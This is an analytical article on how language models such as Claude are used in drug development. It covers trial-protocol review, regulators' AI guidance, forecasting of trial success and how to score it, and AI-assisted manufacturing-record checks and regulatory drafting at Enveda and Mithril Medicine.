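*ClinicalReTrial* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, in which several AI agents delete, modify or add parts of a protocol to remove likely causes of failure. A language model checks each change for safety, using databases of drugs, diseases and published research. This is better than no check, but for a new medicine the crucial information is often in the company's unpublished animal studies.

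In an invented example, a new drug disturbed the heart rhythm of dogs at high doses, so the trial protocol excludes people with heart-rhythm problems. In an elderly population, this rules out many patients. The exclusion would look like a good one to delete to a model trying to enlarge the pool of eligible patients, and nothing in the public databases would indicate otherwise. A company using its own data, as Bristol Myers Squibb does, can avoid this mistake if the model reads the animal results and connects them to the exclusion.

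### The cost of changing a protocol

Companies can fix a faulty plan after a trial has started only through a formal amendment, and regulators and ethics committees have to approve substantial ones. Kenneth Getz and colleagues at Tufts University reported in 2016 that 57% of protocols had at least one substantial amendment, and that companies considered 45% of these avoidable. The median direct cost of a substantial amendment was $141,000 in Phase 2 and $535,000 in Phase 3. In a 2024 update, the share of protocols with an amendment had risen to 76%, with an average of 3.3 amendments each. Putting an amendment into effect took an average of 260 days.

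If a model's review prevented even one avoidable amendment per trial, the savings would easily cover the cost of running the model. The delay an amendment causes probably matters more to the company than its direct cost. But some amendments respond to new safety findings, and a team that became reluctant to amend would be worse off.

Researchers could use past trials to test whether models can help. They would give a model the original protocols, without the amendments, and ask which parts were likely to need changing. They could then compare its answers with the parts the companies did change, and count the false alarms, since a model that flagged every part would catch every change. The trials would have to be recent or unpublished, because otherwise the model might reproduce the amended version from its training data.

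### Regulators' guidance on AI

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce information supporting regulatory decisions about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency recommends that the company define the question the AI will help answer, assess the harm a wrong answer could do, and gather evidence that the model is reliable enough for that use. FDA guidance of this type does not bind companies, even when final.

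The draft doesn't cover drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only make a company more efficient, such as internal workflows, allocating resources and drafting submissions, as long as they don't affect patients' safety, the medicine's quality or the reliability of a study's results. An internal estimate of a trial's chance of success seems to fit this exclusion, because the company uses it to decide where to spend money and doesn't offer it to the FDA as evidence. The draft would cover a model that decides during a trial which patients need close monitoring.

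A stopping rule that Claude has drafted is harder to classify. It affects patients' safety, but the company's doctors have to adopt it, and the FDA sees the rule itself when it reviews the plan for the first trial. The guidance probably doesn't cover a draft that people check and take responsibility for, but it might cover a rule that the company can justify only by pointing to the model.

The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper, adopted in September 2024, has a wider scope, covering AI from drug discovery to the monitoring of medicines already on sale. It calls for more scrutiny where a model could harm patients or influence a regulator's decision. Unlike the FDA, it doesn't exclude internal planning, but a planning aid that people check would normally count as low risk. The company remains responsible in any case. In January 2026 the two agencies published ten shared principles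 for AI in drug development, which are also not binding.

For now, regulators influence AI-drafted plans more through ordinary protocol review than through guidance on AI. An FDA reviewer can object to an unsafe dose whether a person or a model proposed it, and the company then has to defend its choice. *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, a technical report on using language models in trials, includes a checklist that would help the company do so. It recommends recording the model and version, restricting the model to approved sources, and naming the people responsible for the statistics and references before the work begins.

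## Estimating a trial's probability of success, and how well software does it

Whether a planned trial is worth running depends largely on how likely it is to succeed. Most companies begin with a base rate, the share of similar medicines that succeeded in the past, and adjust it for what they know about their own medicine. According to *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Doane, 2025), they often make this adjustment by interviewing the experts on the project team, which is slow and makes the estimate vulnerable to their biases, including their interest in the project going ahead.

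A language model can estimate a trial's probability of success in minutes. Pourdehnad did not indicate how accurate Claude's estimates are. Other researchers have tested language models on several hundred recent trials and found that they did better than chance but were wrong often enough to matter.

### Base rates by phase and disease

The most widely used base rates come from the American biotechnology trade association BIO and its partners, who followed medicines from Phase 1 to approval between 2011 and 2020.

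| Step | All medicines | Cancer medicines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 28.9% | 24.6% |
| Phase 3 to application | 57.8% | 47.7% |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9% | 5.3% |

The bottom row is the product of the four above it (for all medicines, 0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079). The biggest drop comes in Phase 2, when companies usually get their first real evidence about whether the medicine works.

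The choice of comparison group can change the estimate several-fold. BIO counts blood cancers as cancers, so the 5.3% rate for cancer drugs is the closer match for one of Bristol Myers Squibb's blood-cancer drugs. A hurried analyst might instead use the rate for blood diseases, which was the highest of any area at about 24% from Phase 1 to approval, but that rate is for conditions such as haemophilia and anaemia.

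Estimated success rates also depend on the period and the method. An earlier edition of the BIO report, covering 2006 to 2015, gave a success rate of 9.6% from Phase 1 to approval, or 11.9% excluding cancer programmes. Medicines for rare diseases did better than average at every phase, as did programmes that used a biomarker (a measurable sign, such as a gene or protein) to select patients.

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) found an average success rate of 14.3% between 2006 and 2022, looking only at large companies, with individual companies ranging from 8% to 23%. Schuhmacher's team compared the number of medicines that entered Phase 1 with the number approved, because they think that multiplying the rates for each step introduces bias. Some of the gap is probably real, since a large company can be choosy about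 what it tests. For a company the size of Bristol Myers Squibb, 8% may therefore be a pessimistic starting point.

BIO's figures also differ slightly from trial success rates because they count a medicine as a success when it moves to the next step. A company may drop a medicine that met its endpoint because a competitor has a better medicine, or continue with one that missed its endpoint. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted trials instead in *DeepImagine*, and found that 50.45% of 14,451 recent Phase 2 and 3 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov failed to meet their main objectives. So about half of these trials succeeded, even though fewer than a third of medicines get from Phase 2 to Phase 3. Checking a forecast of one rate against the other would therefore make an accurate forecast look wrong.

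### From power to assurance

A base rate ignores how the medicine itself has done so far. Statisticians can include those results when they calculate assurance.

The calculation is easiest if every effect is measured in standard errors of the planned trial. A standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between a trial's estimate and the true effect. The trial is positive if its estimate is above 1.96. If the true effect is m, the estimate will fall around m with a spread of 1, and the power (the chance of a positive result) is Φ(m − 1.96), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. For 90% power, m has to be 1.28 above the threshold, so m = 3.24.

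In reality the team doesn't know the true effect. Suppose its beliefs about the effect form a bell curve with mean m and spread s. The estimate can now miss m for two independent reasons, the luck of the new trial and the team's error about the medicine. The variances add, so

assurance = Φ((m − 1.96) / √(1 + s²))

Suppose the team's beliefs come entirely from an earlier trial a quarter the size of the planned one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of patients, so the earlier trial's standard error is twice the planned trial's, and s = 2. The assurance is then Φ(1.28 / √5), or about 72%, even though the design has 90% power.

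Even 72% is likely to be too high. A company tends to plan the larger trial because the smaller one went well, and small trials that go well have usually had some luck. If the team cuts the expected effect to 60% of the earlier result, m falls to 1.94, almost exactly on the threshold, and the assurance is about 50%. (A careful statistician would reduce s as well. Here that makes almost no difference, because with m on the threshold the answer is about 50% whatever the spread.)

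The bell curve may also be optimistic because, with m = 3.24 and s = 2, it leaves only a 5% chance that the medicine is useless or harmful, which seems too low given the record of medicines in Phase 2. A team could add a separate 40% chance that the medicine does nothing. The probability of success would then be 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.025, or about 44%.

Enrolling more patients raises assurance only modestly. Doubling the size of the trial in the original example raises the power from 90% to more than 99%, but the assurance only from 72% to 81%.

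A spreadsheet can do this arithmetic. It is harder to decide how far to discount an earlier result and how likely the medicine is to do nothing, and reasonable choices moved the answer from 72% to 44%. If Claude improves on the company's forecasts, it will probably be by informing these judgments, finding similar medicines whose early results held up and those whose results didn't.

### What counted as success for admilparant

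In October 2026, Bristol Myers Squibb published a Phase 3 result for admilparant, its experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar for no known reason. Any forecaster would find the result hard to score. The trial was at a later stage than the early trials on which the company reports using Claude, but its numbers are public.

*ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports a Phase 2 trial in which 278 patients with the disease took one of two doses or a placebo for 26 weeks. Lung capacity, measured as a percentage of what a healthy person would have, fell by 1.2 points on 60 mg and by 2.7 on placebo, a difference of 1.4 points after rounding (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 3.0). The company has described this as a 62% relative reduction in the decline, but the rounded figures give about 56%. The company had specified two ways of calculating the endpoint in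 advance (Business Wire, 2023), which may explain the gap. The confidence interval includes zero, which a forecaster who read only the 62% figure would not have known.

The Phase 3 trial had about 1,255 patients, so its groups were about 4.5 times as large as those in Phase 2. If the expected effect is set to the Phase 2 difference, the formulas give 96% power and 78% assurance for the 60 mg dose. If it is set to 60% of that difference, the assurance is 55%. These figures are rough because the Phase 3 trial lasted 52 weeks and measured lung capacity in millilitres.

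On 12 October the company announced that the 60 mg dose had met the trial's main objective. The 120 mg dose also slowed the decline, but not by a statistically significant amount. The company called the trial a success, while Trung Huynh, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, called the higher dose's failure "confounding" (Gardner, 2026, *Bristol Myers dips on 'confounding' lung drug results*). The announcement gave no effect sizes, so outsiders can't tell whether the two doses had very different effects or similar ones just either side of the significance threshold.

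After this, a 78% forecast that "the trial will meet its main objective" looks good, but the same forecast that "the 120 mg dose will beat placebo" looks bad. Neither forecast covers whether regulators will approve the drug. Two weeks earlier, Gardner (2026), in *Bristol Myers trial revisions shake confidence in new class of fibrosis drugs*, had reported a "limited number" of liver-related safety events in testing of admilparant, including a patient's death. It is unclear whether the drug was responsible.

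Success is even harder to define in the early trials that Claude assesses. Many Phase 1 trials have no placebo group, and people often call one a success if the company decides to continue developing the drug. But if Claude's estimate influences that decision, a low estimate can lead the company to stop, and the trial would then count as a failure. A forecaster can avoid this by predicting a result measured in patients, such as whether at least 30% of them respond at the chosen dose.

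### Scoring a forecaster

Researchers were building programs to predict trial results years before ChatGPT. They often score these programs by AUC, the chance that a program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen successful trial than to a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A 2019 model by Andrew Lo and colleagues predicted drug approvals with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.81, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*. One of its strongest predictors was the outcome of the drug's trials, which a team planning an early trial doesn't have. A later program, inClinico, was trained on more than 55,000 trials that began before 2018 and predicted which drugs would move from Phase 2 to Phase 3, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Its developers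 reported an AUC of 0.88. They also published some forecasts before the results were known, and 79% of the handful that could be checked were correct.

HINT, a better-known program from 2022, combines data on the molecule, the disease and the entry criteria. It got F1 scores of 0.665, 0.620 and 0.847 in phases 1, 2 and 3. F1 combines the share of successful trials that a program identifies with the share of its predicted successes that are correct. When most trials succeed, a program can score well without telling successes from failures. If 70% succeed, for example, predicting success every time gets 0.82. Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on more recent trials with a stricter version of F1 that gives failures equal weight, and it scored only 0.556, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

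Early language models overestimated trials' chances of success. *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024) compared several with HINT and found that the best, GPT-4o, had trouble identifying trials that would fail, while HINT was good at it. Sacha Schermerhorn, who runs the biotechnology company Babylon, has a plausible explanation. Researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures, so a model trained on the literature will predict success by default.

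None of these scores measures calibration. If a program halved every probability it gave, its AUC would stay the same, but a company that relied on the numbers would cancel far too many trials. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that yes-or-no accuracy hides the same problem, since forecasts of 55% and 95% both count as "yes".

The usual remedy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a 90% forecast of rain, which scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

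If 30% of trials succeed, a forecaster who always answers 30% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, but can't tell the company which trial to run. Claude would need a lower (better) score than that to be worth consulting.

### Trials that finished before the training data ended

The result of a trial from 2023 is probably in a current language model's training data. It may have appeared in a journal, a press release and several investors' newsletters, so a model asked to "predict" it can answer correctly without forecasting anything. Researchers call this leakage, and it makes most tests of language models on old trials close to worthless.

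Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), a study of which drug targets will enter trials, includes the sentence "You have no access to information beyond this date" in its prompts. This instruction doesn't change what the model learned in training, and nobody can be sure how much it changes the model's answer.

Researchers can at least look for signs of leakage. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, had models judge whether cancer trials had succeeded. They removed more and more of the text to see whether a trial's identifiers alone could prompt an answer. They also changed the reported outcomes to see whether the models would follow the new evidence or still give the original result, which would mean they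 weren't relying on the text.

Leaks can also come from the documents the tester supplies. A registry entry for a trial that stopped early may show how many patients joined instead of how many were planned. A company's list of its current medicines may include a Phase 3 trial, which reveals that Phase 2 went reasonably well.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the most care to avoid these problems in *CT Open*. They collected trials whose results became public only after a fixed date, and used several search systems to exclude any with earlier traces of results online. A researcher then checked 50 of the trials for leaks by hand, spending two to four hours on each. The researcher found one possible leak, a LinkedIn post with a blurry photograph of a conference poster, and the team removed that trial.

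### Language models on recent trials

CT Open has two finished sets of questions, one on 314 trials with no public results before 31 January 2025 and the other on 240 trials with none before 31 August 2025. Most questions are about whether a treatment will do significantly better than its comparison on a particular measure. A smaller number are about whether the trial, or at least one group in it, will meet an endpoint. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

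| Forecaster | Better than comparison, January set | Better than comparison, August set | Meets endpoint, January set | Meets endpoint, August set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 74% | 78% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 80% | 58% |
| o3-mini | 68% | 72% | 70% | 59% |
| Random forest | 64% | 62% | 72% | 66% |
| Simple neural network | 58% | 68% | 72% | 68% |

The last two rows show older kinds of program, trained on about 7,000 earlier trials. They did worse than the language models on the first type of question but better than all of them on the endpoint questions in the August set.

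Claude Opus 4.5's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so it may have included results from the January set. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains why Opus led on several measures there and fell behind on the August set. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5's training data ended before either date, and its score on the endpoint questions fell by 19 points, nearly as much as Opus's 22. The August endpoint questions may have been harder. The January set also had only about 80 endpoint questions and the August set about 150, so some of the drop could be chance.

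Giving the models about 15 similar finished trials helped a little. They often found the right trial for comparison but overlooked the important difference. In one case, a small open model found an earlier trial called MARVEL but didn't take into account that the new trial, MIRACLE, was enrolling exactly the patients MARVEL had excluded. Letting o3-mini search the web gave mixed results and cost more than $1,000, though it did find one useful clue on a patient's blog.

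Zheng and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the makers of CT Open, got much better results by breaking the comparison into steps. The model starts with a finished trial and its result. It adjusts the number of patients to match the new trial and estimates how the result would change. Then it does the same for the treatment, the endpoint and the entry criteria, one at a time. The researchers do this for seven finished trials and average the estimates.

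They tested the method on 701 questions from the August set and scored it with the version of F1 that gives failures equal weight. Asked directly, GPT-5 scored 69.4 out of 100. It scored 72.4 when it also saw similar trials, 76.2 when it worked in steps from one of them, and 80.8 when it worked from seven. Seven runs from the same finished trial scored 75.8, so most of the added gain came from different starting points rather than repetition. A much smaller model trained for the four steps did about as well as GPT-5.

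This is the most encouraging result so far, and a company could copy the method with Claude fairly easily. But the question set was already public when the method was tested on it, and the work doesn't include forecasts recorded before the results came out. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are also about a year old, and newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, may well do better.

Training on a particular company's judgement may help too. Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes* reports that the two companies adapted o3-mini with data from 430 trials and a grading system designed by Babylon's drug hunters. The AUC on a blinded set of studies rose from 0.65 to 0.84. The companies gave no breakdown by stage, so most of the gain could be in late trials, where more written material is available.

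Bristol Myers Squibb can also give Claude its unpublished results, but more information doesn't always improve a model's forecasts. In early experiments by Wang and colleagues, adding animal studies and other preclinical evidence consistently made the models' forecasts worse.

### Evidence on calibration

CT Open and *DeepImagine* score answers, not probabilities, so they give a company little idea whether to believe a language model's estimate of 35%. Doane's results are more helpful. He trained BioBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on trials from before 2019 and tested it on neuroscience trials from 2019 to June 2024. The model had an AUC of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.185, which he says is 40% less squared error than industry benchmarks would give.

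That comparison makes the model look better than it should. If 0.185 is 40% lower than the benchmarks' score, the benchmarks scored about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. This is probably because industry benchmarks mostly count medicines that move to the next phase, while Doane's trials were labelled as successes or failures from various public sources. The model's 0.185 is still clearly better than 0.25, but a fairer comparison would be with the success rate of similar trials under the same labels.

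The closest evidence about Claude comes from another field. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents designed research experiments and forecast the results. On average, the probabilities from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low, while those from three of OpenAI's GPT-6 models were too high. If Claude similarly underestimates clinical trials' chances of success, a company that took its figures literally would drop too many medicines. The company could correct for this once it had enough finished trials to measure the error.

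### What a filter does to 100 candidates

Suppose a company has 100 medicines ready for Phase 2, of which 30 would succeed, and it uses a forecast to decide which to test. The forecast passes 80% of the medicines that would succeed and rejects 60% of those that would fail, so its balanced accuracy is 70%. This is close to what language models scored on the main type of question in CT Open. The last row of the table shows a less strict forecast, which passes 90% of the medicines that would succeed and rejects 40% of those that would fail.

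| | Medicines tested | Successes | Success rate | Good medicines discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0 |
| Filter | 52 | 24 | 46% | 6 |
| Gentler filter | 69 | 27 | 39% | 3 |

The filter raises the success rate from 30% to 46% and saves 48 trials, 42 of them on medicines that wouldn't have worked, but patients get six fewer medicines. Whether this is a good trade depends mainly on money. A company that can afford only 52 trials would get about 16 successes by choosing at random, so the filter gives it eight more. A company that can afford all 100 gives up one good medicine for every eight trials it saves. If a trial costs $20 million, eight cost $160 million, and a medicine that has succeeded in Phase 2 can easily be worth more than that, so this company might do better with the gentler filter or with none.

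A company that uses the filter never finds out which six good medicines it discarded, because discarded medicines produce no trial results. It sees 24 successes out of 52 and concludes that the forecasts are working. A filter that discarded 15 good medicines could give an equally high success rate if it also discarded enough bad ones.

### A test of whether Claude adds anything

The only way to avoid leakage is to record forecasts before the results exist. Formation Bio, a company that buys and develops medicines, does this with its own AI system, Delphi. *Introducing Delphi* describes storing each forecast in a dated record that nobody can change afterwards. It reports a correct forecast for abdakibart, a drug for a painful skin disease, and discusses a couple of others, but it gives no overall accuracy. A company that keeps such records can still choose which forecasts to discuss.

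Bristol Myers Squibb could run a more informative test along these lines:

1. The company lists every early trial due to report in the next year. For each one it writes down what counts as success, dose by dose, and what happens to the forecast if the trial stops early.
2. It freezes the data on each medicine, so that the project team and Claude have the same files.
3. The team records a probability without seeing Claude's, and Claude gives one without seeing the team's.
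4. For half of the trials, chosen at random, the team sees Claude's forecast and reasoning and then revises its own. For the other half, it takes a second look without Claude.
5. Someone outside the project stores all the forecasts, with the model version and the prompt, and scores them when the results arrive. The base rate gets a score too.

The fourth step matters most because a team's forecast might improve just because it thought again, and comparison with the half without Claude would reveal that. Claude can be useful without beating the team, because combining their forecasts can beat either one if the two make different mistakes. In *rTaste*, the average of six models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.192 for the agent that had designed the experiment.

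During the test, the company would have to keep Claude's forecasts out of its decisions about which trials to run, or it would never see the results of the trials that Claude rated poorly. This is easier to accept while nobody knows whether the forecasts are accurate. But if Claude gave a trial a 3% chance for a convincing reason, such as a safety problem the team had missed, the doctors couldn't ethically ignore it, so the company would need a rule for such cases in advance.

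The larger problem is sample size. Suppose Claude improves the team's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18, and the difference between the two forecasts' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across trials, which is a reasonable guess. Even if every trial gets both forecasts, detecting the improvement with 80% power would require about 440 trials. Giving half the trials one forecast and half the other would require more. No single company finishes that many early trials, even in several years.

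Several companies could speed this up by pooling their scores without revealing the medicines. Claude and the team could also forecast outcomes that each trial provides many of, such as the rate of side effects at each dose or how quickly patients join. The company could also use old Phase 1 trials whose results it never published, since US law generally doesn't require companies to post them. Those results are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. The frozen files would have to end before the trial did, because one later email about "the next study" could reveal the result.

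Outsiders can already run a public version without the company's data. CT Open accepts forecasts from anyone four times a year, and the next deadline on its published schedule is the end of February 2027. Johnson reports that a second Phase 3 trial of admilparant, in about 1,057 people with a related group of lung diseases, should have its first results in early 2027. A forecast for that trial would need to specify the dose.

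## Choosing targets and preparing the documents needed before a trial

Three other projects in Anthropic's October update concern the work that comes before an early trial, which usually takes years. The Column Group, an investment firm, uses Claude to judge targets, and the biotechnology company Enveda uses it on manufacturing records and regulatory documents. Mithril Medicine, which Anthropic now owns, ran a whole preclinical programme with one full-time employee and a lot of help from Claude.

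### Pleiades and its 45 pairs

The Column Group wants to know whether cheaper and faster drug discovery would persuade investors to back riskier ideas. Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs $50 million to take an idea to its first evidence in patients, and that good evidence would make the programme worth $1 billion. Investors break even if the idea has a 5% chance of working. If the cost falls to $25 million, they break even at 2.5%, and some ideas that nobody would have funded become reasonable bets.

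The firm is setting up a company called Pleiades, in which a small team would run more programmes, and more complicated ones, than a team of its size normally could. Its first Claude skill assesses whether a target is worth researching, and Pleiades has run it on 45 target-disease pairs. The update doesn't report the criteria, the verdict on any pair, or whether anyone checked the verdicts, so readers can't judge from it how well the skill works.

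Assessing target-disease pairs makes sense because a target can be right for one disease and wrong for another. Drugs that block TNF, a protein involved in inflammation, transformed the treatment of rheumatoid arthritis. But they failed in large trials for heart failure, and one made multiple sclerosis worse.

Drug companies ask much the same questions about any pair, and the Pleiades skill presumably covers most of them:

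- Does the target cause the disease, or does it only change when people are ill?
- Can a medicine reach the target and alter it?
- What else does the target do in the body, and what would go wrong without it?
- Is there a measurement that would show within a year or two whether the medicine is working?
- How many competitors are already working on it?

The best answer to the first question often comes from genetics. Some people are born with a broken copy of the gene for PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol. They have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and seem otherwise healthy, which suggested that a drug could safely block PCSK9. Such drugs now exist and work. In 2024, Minikel and colleagues found that medicines with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to approval as those without it.

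A target can look good on every criterion and still fail. BACE1 is an enzyme that helps make the amyloid found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. It had genetic support as a target because a rare mutation that hinders the enzyme seems to protect against the disease. Several companies made drugs that blocked BACE1 and lowered amyloid as planned, but none of the drugs helped patients, and some made their thinking slightly worse.

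Claude could save a lot of time on this work, since the evidence is scattered across thousands of papers and databases. But it might confuse the amount of evidence with its strength. A target with 5,000 papers will have hundreds that support it, while a new target may have only 20 papers. A skill with this bias would steer Pleiades towards crowded, familiar targets, which is roughly the opposite of what The Column Group wants. Pleiades could reduce the bias by having Claude judge each important study separately and list what evidence is still missing.

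Whether the medicines are approved won't show if the skill works, at least not soon. Suppose Pleiades starts programmes on 10 of the 45 pairs and five reach Phase 1. At the industry's 7.9% success rate from Phase 1 to approval, there is about a 66% chance that none of the five is approved. If the skill doubled the success rate, that chance would still be about 42%, and the company would have waited most of a decade for the results.

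A better test would use unpublished failures. As an investor in biotechnology companies, Pleiades probably knows of targets that its companies dropped after disappointing laboratory results. Claude can't have read about those results in training, so Pleiades could mix the abandoned pairs with promising ones and see whether the skill ranks the abandoned ones lower. It could also run the skill several times on each pair, because a verdict that changes from run to run shouldn't decide where millions of dollars go.

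### The application for a first trial

The investigational new drug application, which a company files with the FDA before a first trial, has six main parts.

| Part | What it contains | Where the facts come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General plan | What the company wants to learn in the next year of trials, and why | The company's own strategy |
| Investigator's brochure | A summary, for the doctors running the trial, of what is known about the medicine and its risks | Mostly the other parts |
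| Protocol | Who enters the trial, what they receive and what the doctors measure | The company's doctors and statisticians |
| Chemistry, manufacturing and controls | What the substance is, how the company makes it, how pure it is and how long it keeps | Manufacturing records and laboratory tests |
| Pharmacology and toxicology | What the medicine does in cells and animals, and which doses cause harm | Reports of the animal studies |
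| Previous human experience | Results from any earlier use in people | Usually nothing, for a new medicine |

An ethics committee also reviews the protocol, the brochure and the patient consent form. European regulators ask for similar information under different headings.

The toxicology usually takes longest to produce. The main safety studies have to follow good laboratory practice, a set of rules for record-keeping and quality checks. For a chemical compound, the company normally doses two species, one of them a rodent, for at least as long as people will take the medicine in the trial. An antibody that binds a human protein may not bind the rat's version, so toxicologists have to find a species in which it does, often a monkey.

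Much of the writing is copying facts from one document to another. A single toxicology result can appear in a study report, a summary table, the investigator's brochure and the protocol. A language model should be good at this, but an early mistake can spread to every later document. Faster writing also doesn't shorten the animal studies, because the animals still have to receive the medicine for the full length of the study.

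### Enveda's manufacturing records

Enveda searches plants and microbes for possible medicines and has three candidates in human testing for immune diseases and obesity (Wu, 2026, *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding*). 龙 reports that its manufacturing chemists used to spend up to 75% of their time on documents. The average chemist probably spent less.

Some of this time goes to batch records. Workers making a batch of medicine write down each ingredient they weigh, each temperature and time, and who checked it. Quality staff read the record before they release the batch for patients. A gap may mean only that somebody forgot to sign, or that a step went wrong. The reviewer often has to look elsewhere in the record to find out which.

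Enveda and Anthropic tested a document checker on 1,061 pages of these records from a Phase 2 manufacturing campaign. Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026) gives the fullest account. Four Enveda reviewers and some outside consultants checked the same pages and found 11 problems that needed action. The checker found all 11 and flagged 7 more, which Enveda considered relevant and resolved with the manufacturer. A member of Enveda's quality team judged the findings by asking what an auditor would likely raise.

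The seven extra problems are good evidence that the checker is useful, because a company doesn't normally go back to its manufacturer about trivial or imaginary errors. Dan Wee, Enveda's chief execution officer, called them "seven major findings". Auditors use "major" for problems that could affect the medicine or that seriously break the rules, but Wee may have meant it loosely. Neither Anthropic's update nor Health Data Management describes any of the 18 problems.

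The perfect score on the 11 known problems needs more caution, because the software found them over several runs, while the time saving comes from a single run. If each run had an independent 80% chance of finding each problem, a single run would find all 11 only about 9% of the time. Three runs combined would find them all about 92% of the time, but someone would have to sort through three sets of flags.

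Neither account gives the number of false alarms. The one reported misreading was of a handwritten note, which the software had marked for a person to verify. The run took 2.8 hours, including the time people spent deciding which flags were real, so if each flag took five minutes to check, there can't have been many more than 30 flags, including the real problems. Checking hundreds of false alarms would have cancelled out the time saved.

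The same review took people 25.9 hours, according to 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), so the time fell by 89%. That seems to be the total for Enveda's four reviewers, or about six and a half hours each. If they divided the pages between them, they spent about a minute and a half on each page. If each read everything, they spent about 22 seconds a page, which might explain how they missed seven problems. In that case, a company that normally uses one reviewer would save only 57% of the time, although one reviewer would probably miss more problems than four.

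The 89% cut in review time comes from one comparison on one set of records, though Udinmwen's headline presents it as a cut in pharmaceutical document review times in general. Records from another factory could have worse handwriting or a different layout. Enveda could learn more by planting errors in copies of several manufacturers' records, which would also reveal the kinds of problem that people and software both miss and that the current test can't detect.

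Enveda has published an example of the checker on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so other companies can try it on their own records. Claude gets read-only copies of Enveda's records, while the official versions stay in the company's existing document system. Enveda's staff decide whether each flag matters.

This separation probably also makes compliance easier. In a guide for life-sciences companies, Anthropic advises that software supporting regulated manufacturing needs validation, controlled changes and a complete audit trail. Validation means showing that the software reliably does what it should. This is difficult for a language model because it may flag different problems on different runs, and its maker replaces it every few months. Enveda can avoid some of the difficulty if its official records never depend on the model's answer.

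### Four hours and three months

Claude also drafted two regulatory documents for Enveda. According to Anthropic's update, one took 4 hours, compared with about 3 months for similar work done by people. The update does not name the documents or specify whether the 3 months are working time or elapsed time.

If the three months were full-time work, they would come to about 520 hours, and Claude's 4 hours would be 130 times as fast. If a writer instead spent 80 hours on the document and the rest of the three months waiting for data and colleagues' comments, Claude would be 20 times as fast, and most of the waiting would remain. The three months seem more likely to be elapsed time, since people usually mean that when they say how long a document takes. The 4 hours may or may not include time for someone to check the draft.

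At least one of Claude's drafts needed a correction. Health Data Management reports that Enveda's reviewers found a unit-conversion error in an AI-drafted investigator's brochure and fixed it before the brochure went to the FDA as part of an application. The size of the error and the quantity involved are unknown.

Such errors can be dangerous, because companies use animal doses to set the first human dose. Suppose rats tolerate 50 mg of a drug per kilogram. The same dose per kilogram has a different effect in a small animal than in a person, so the FDA's standard method multiplies the rat figure by about 0.16, giving 8 mg per kilogram for a person. It then divides by at least 10 for safety. A 60 kg person would start on 48 mg. If the writer forgot the rat-to-human conversion, the starting dose would be 300 mg.

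Enveda's reviewers caught their error, so the process worked that time. But people find it hard to check hundreds of plausible numbers with full attention, especially when the first two hundred are right. Companies would do better to have an ordinary program do the conversions and link every number in the draft to its source table.

Enveda was willing to submit the corrected brochure under its own name in a real application, which is still fairly strong evidence of usefulness. Health Data Management doesn't report how the FDA responded.

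### Mithril Medicine

Mithril Medicine's work is the update's closest example of a whole drug programme run with Claude. Cody Tranbarger, a former biotechnology investor, started the company in 2025 with help from the venture capital firm Atlas Venture, and Anthropic bought it in July 2026 for an undisclosed price. Tranbarger now works on Mithril's two programmes at Anthropic and plans to start more. Anthropic had also bought Coefficient Bio, whose team works on AI for drug research, in April for a reported $400 million.

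凤凰网 gives the most detailed account of how Mithril worked. Tranbarger was its only full-time employee, with part-time scientific advisers, and 11 outside laboratories did the experiments. Tranbarger chose the direction of the research and judged the results. Claude organised contracts, tracked progress, drafted emails, handled data and helped plan experiments. Mithril went from an idea to encouraging results in mice in less than 18 months.

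Small companies that hire outside laboratories for nearly everything existed long before language models. They usually have a handful of employees, so Claude may have replaced a few operations staff and perhaps a junior scientist. That saving would matter to a company working on a disease too rare to attract much money. It is less clear whether Claude sped up the science, because there is no similar programme without Claude for comparison.

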